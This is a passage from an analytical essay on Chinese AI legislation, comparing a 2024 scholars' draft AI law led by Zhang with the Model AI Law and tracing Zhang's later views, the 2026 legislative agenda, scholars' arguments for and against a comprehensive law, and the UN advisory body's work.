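The bigger difference is that a company on the Model AI Law's list can't start without a licence, while under the scholars' draft a company can usually launch first and register after regulators notify it that its system is critical. Wang and colleagues see this as a shift in favour of innovation. All five of their names also appear among the creators of a later version of the Model AI Law, so they had no obvious reason to present the scholars' draft too favourably.

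They may still overstate how open the scholars' draft is. Article 49 keeps any licence that other laws or administrative regulations require. Article 53 does not expressly let regulators refuse a filing, but it lets them ask for more material without limiting how often. Filing for generative AI had already turned into something close to licensing, and the same could happen under the draft.

The two projects have a lot in common on other points. Zhou's essay also supports fair use of training data and reduced liability for free open-source AI. Legal Daily reported that version 3.0 of the Model AI Law was released in March 2025. This version keeps the negative list and, according to *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, has a safe harbour for generative AI. These ideas were common among Chinese experts by then, so their presence in the scholars' draft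 is weak evidence of Zhang's influence.

### Does the draft lighten the burden?

Zhang argues that the category of critical AI eases the burden on ordinary developers, because the heaviest duties fall on a few important systems. Whether it does depends on how many systems regulators call critical. The category includes AI with a significant effect on life, freedom or dignity, which could cover software for hiring or dispatching delivery riders as well as triage. For foundation models, the draft bases the threshold on computing power, parameters and scale of use but gives no figures, while Zhang's essay refers to a level of capability, which isn't quite the same test.

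Developers and providers of ordinary systems would also have to assess risks before launch and after any significant change, keep logs, watch for attacks and report major incidents. Article 41 softens this a little by letting companies match their precautions to the risk and the cost. Even so, a company that sells software for spotting faulty machine parts would face new duties, since none of the CAC's three sets of rules covers such software. The draft is lighter than a law that treated every system as critical, but for this company it is heavier than the rules of 2023.

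Cheng also pointed out that small companies often knew little about the existing rules, and that treating every company alike could give large ones an advantage. Cheng therefore proposed simpler filing and fewer items to register for small firms. The draft offers small firms access to public computing power and data but does not lighten their duties. A ten-person start-up with a triage product would have to set up a specialized security department, just like the largest company in the market.

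## What has Zhang said about AI legislation in China and at the United Nations?

After the draft came out, Zhang's public comments were mostly about rules that China already had or was about to introduce, and much less about a future AI law. The official law slipped down the government's agenda in 2025 and returned in 2026 under a vaguer description.

### From the launch to the labelling rules

At the launch in March 2024, Zhang told the Global Times that the draft could help prevent security risks and guide the "healthy, orderly and benevolent" development of the industry. She added that it showed China's "proposition and wisdom" in international AI governance. Her wording is close to official language, and the newspaper doesn't quote her on any particular article of the draft. Cheng Ying was more concrete, saying that the EU sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans some uses outright,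 while the draft concentrates on regulating critical AI. Cheng also thought the EU was setting rules early to gain leverage in later negotiations, an argument that Zhang's remark about Chinese wisdom fits.

In March 2025 the CAC and three other authorities issued binding measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author calls Zhang a close friend, translated her commentary on the measures. In it, Zhang describes a chain of duties that covers the making, spreading and use of synthetic content.

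When someone makes a video with an AI app, the app must put a visible notice on the video and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. When the video is posted on a social network, the network must check the metadata for the hidden label. If it finds the label, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the uploader says they used AI, it must tell viewers that the video may be AI-generated. If it only detects traces of AI, it must tell them that the video is suspected to be AI-generated.

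According to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, Zhang said that the people working on the rules paid considerable attention to what platforms should do about unlabelled uploads. The new rule resembles the "full chain" governance in her 2024 paper with the Hangzhou court, because it gives duties to platforms as well as to whoever made the content.

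Zhang also argues that the value of labelling has become an international consensus, but her examples don't all support this equally. The EU's AI Act imposes labelling duties, but the American document she cites only lists technical methods, and the British bill had only had its first reading, a formality without debate. The Chinese rule also has a gap, because a provider may supply content without the visible label if the user agrees to take on the duty of labelling it, and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

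Zhang expects labelling to shift from showing whether a machine made the content to showing whether the content is "sufficiently reliable". This would be a much bigger task, because someone would have to check what a video claims, which is not necessary for labelling it as synthetic.

In the commentary, Zhang presents labelling as a refinement of the CAC's earlier rules, a way of thinking that became the main theme of her next article. The commentary doesn't discuss a general AI law.

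### Did Zhang change her mind in 2026?

In her April 2026 China Daily article, Zhang describes China's approach as a series of responses to particular problems, starting with recommendation algorithms. The newest measures, from 2026, cover "anthropomorphic" services such as virtual companions. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to a machine and give more protection to vulnerable groups such as children and the elderly. Zhang worries that people may become emotionally dependent on these systems.

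She calls this approach "small, fast and targeted" and offers it as an alternative to governing AI through a single framework. She writes that effective governance may "depend less on a unified grand design" than on the ability to respond to risks and refine the rules. This sounds like a retreat for Zhang, who was the lead drafter of a 96-article draft AI law.

But Zhang also writes that the "interim" status of the 2023 measures on generative AI leaves room for "a more comprehensive AI law as the technology matures", and she ends by calling China's approach part of "an ongoing transition toward a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework". So she still expects a law above the level of departmental rules.

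The slogan is also weaker evidence than it looks. "Small, fast and targeted" is very close to 小快灵 (small, quick and nimble), a stock phrase for short laws on narrow subjects. At a press conference in May 2026, Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, praised this style of lawmaking and promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to a 2026 report on Huanqiu, the Chinese site of the Global Times. Zhang, like Wu, can evidently support both short, narrow laws and comprehensive AI legislation.

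In 2024 Zhang wanted a statute of common principles first, with details to follow in stages. In 2026 she praises a process in which the detailed rules come first and the general law later. Both approaches are gradual, so the 2026 article is compatible with her earlier view of how an AI law should develop. It is much less urgent, however, since "as the technology matures" is a vague deadline and a "framework" need not be a single statute.

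This may be because Zhang was writing for foreign readers about what China had done, and by then China had several sets of rules but no AI law to present as its main achievement.

### The official law from 2024 to late 2026

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned an AI law, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one statute or several smaller rules.

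The wording became stronger in 2026. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that in March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation. The State Council's plan followed on 11 May. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the government intended to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation and improve the law on data, computing power, algorithms and major uses of AI.

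The legislature was more cautious. The Standing Committee's plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*, listed 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, but none on AI. AI appeared at the end of the preparatory projects, in a catch-all item with taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse. Under the plan, the bodies concerned were to research and draft legislation on these subjects, and the Standing Committee would review the results as circumstances allowed. The law on pharmacists, listed next to the AI law on the State Council's 2023 list, was also still pending.

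Later in the year, most of the encouragement for an AI law came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. On 31 July it promised to speed up the legislative process for the law, the technology site IT Home reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised faster work on "foundational and comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the statement and noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

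A day later, at a conference in Wuzhen, a senior prosecutor said that prosecutors would work with legislative and administrative bodies on legal frameworks "such as the AI law", according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026). On 6 November the Standing Committee ended a session after adopting laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. The only AI item in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) is the ratification of an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. China therefore ratified this agreement before its legislature had reviewed a domestic AI bill.

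These statements show real interest in a law, probably more than in 2025, but they are only promises to go faster, and none came with a text or a date. The NDRC's prominence may mean that the government now sees the law largely as economic policy, which would suit the development-minded drafters of 2024, but a couple of press conferences aren't enough evidence to be sure.

There is also no public sign that officials are working from the scholars' draft. None of these officials is reported to have mentioned it or any other academic proposal. Geopolitechs calls the draft "a key reference" for understanding China's direction, which describes its usefulness to readers rather than its use in government.

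Academics are still writing new drafts. In October 2026 four Zhejiang University bodies published version 1.0 of theirs. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The 2024 draft could also be criticized for placing heavy burdens on small firms.

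### The case for waiting

Chinese scholars disagreed in 2026 about how soon China should pass a comprehensive AI law and what it should look like. One fear is that the law would be out of date almost at once. The legal scholar Chen Jidong raised this concern in the title of a 2026 article, *制定即消亡?* ("Enactment, Then Obsolescence?"). The history in Zhang's own article makes this fear easy to understand. A statute written around recommendation feeds in 2022 would have done little to address chatbots, and one written around chatbots in 2023 could easily have missed emotional dependence on virtual companions.

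Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a fuller case for waiting in an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Zhi thinks China should continue with rules for separate fields and pass a unified law when the time is right, partly because industries use AI differently. Courts and local governments can test ideas in the meantime. The state magazine Liaowang, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), similarly presented local AI legislation as exploratory work for later safety rules.

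Zhi says lawmakers first need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it in practice, and how existing rules and supervision work. But Zhi doesn't explain in the same interview how to judge when they know enough, and because AI keeps changing, they might never know enough about how it develops.

Zhang's general-provisions style reasonably addresses the fear that the law will become obsolete, because regulators could replace the details without reopening the law. But it is open to another of Zhi's objections, that comprehensive laws suffer from "excessive generality", in the words of China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview. A duty to keep AI "safe" will last for decades but give a hospital very little guidance. The more specific parts of the scholars' draft would give more guidance, but they are also the most likely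 to become outdated.

Although Zhi favors waiting, Zhi's proposals overlap with Zhang's. Zhi wants to raise algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal level when the time comes, and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, providers and users. Much of the scholars' draft does this. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, wants legislation to focus on a top-level framework that identifies the values at stake and settles who decides what, and by which procedure. This is also close to Zhang's idea of a general statute.

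Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's institute for digital law, has a different objection. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026) argues against early, strict, across-the-board regulation and against basing a law on a list of risks. Sun distinguishes between what a system can do (能), how well it understands and judges (智), and the task it is used for (事), and argues that danger comes from a mismatch between the three. A highly autonomous system whose decisions can't be explained may do little harm in a game but a great deal in medical diagnosis. A limited, explainable system with clear boundaries could be acceptable even in a hospital.

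Sun therefore wants the law to classify AI by the maturity of its abilities as well as by its field of use. In courts and schools, human judgement should come before efficiency. In medicine and driving, both performance and judgement should have to meet binding standards. Media and industry could put efficiency first, within limits that protect copyright, truthfulness and workers.

A law can list several risks without implying that they will all occur together, so part of Sun's argument is unconvincing. Sun thinks that public fear of AI often rests on a mistake about probability, because people imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving at once. The point about classification is stronger, because under the scholars' draft two triage systems of very different quality would probably both count as critical AI.

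Zhang replies to critics of grading that regulators can adjust the grades. This only partly answers the objection, because regulators would still need to know what to measure. Sun suggests measuring reasoning, explanation, the transfer of knowledge to new fields and self-correction, but those tests could become outdated as quickly as any list of risks.

Sun's institute was one of the four bodies behind the Zhejiang draft, which was published four months after the article, so none of this means Sun opposes an AI law.

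Others want the law sooner, including Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, who called in September 2026 for faster work on a basic law on AI (Chen Bin, 2026, *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*). Li's main concern was AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. They would need rules on identity, authorization, record-keeping and control, which a law on content services could easily leave out.

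Court cases are another, though weaker, argument for legislating quickly. Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, in the South China Morning Post, that experts had warned that the lack of a unified framework was making such cases harder to deal with. But a general AI law might have added little in the article's leading example, which a Hangzhou court decided under ordinary labour law. A financial technology company had told a worker that AI could replace him, then fired him when he refused a demotion and a pay cut. The court held that replacing him to save money was not the "material change in objective circumstances" that the law requires for such a dismissal.

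### The UN advisory body

In October 2023, before the scholars' draft, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB) to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend improvements. Zhang was one of its two members from China, along with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The body's 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity.

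The body published an interim report in December 2023, two months after it was formed. The report set out guiding principles and the functions that international institutions would need to perform, such as assessing risks and making standards compatible, but did not specify which institutions should perform them. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024 and found that 118 countries did not take part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

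They made seven main recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a regular policy dialogue between governments and other groups
- an exchange on AI standards
- a network to build countries' AI capacity
- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The members did not recommend an international agency that could enforce rules, though they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

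Governments agreed to the first two proposals in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The World AI Cooperation Organization is a separate Chinese initiative, not one of the UN advisory body's recommendations.

The HLAB completed its task with the final report, so Zhang is better described as a former member. China Daily still listed her as a member in her April 2026 byline. The byline is probably out of date, since she can't be on the new scientific panel, whose two Chinese members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

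Zhang's own account of the work is hard to find in her commentaries. In the one on labelling, she cites a UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024, not a report by the HLAB. Geopolitechs credits her with conveying China's principles and practices in global discussions. She has also led the creation of AI Governance Compass, a website in Chinese and English that explains China's rules to foreign readers. The HLAB's reports don't attribute recommendations to individual members, so readers can't tell from them which proposals Zhang supported or opposed.
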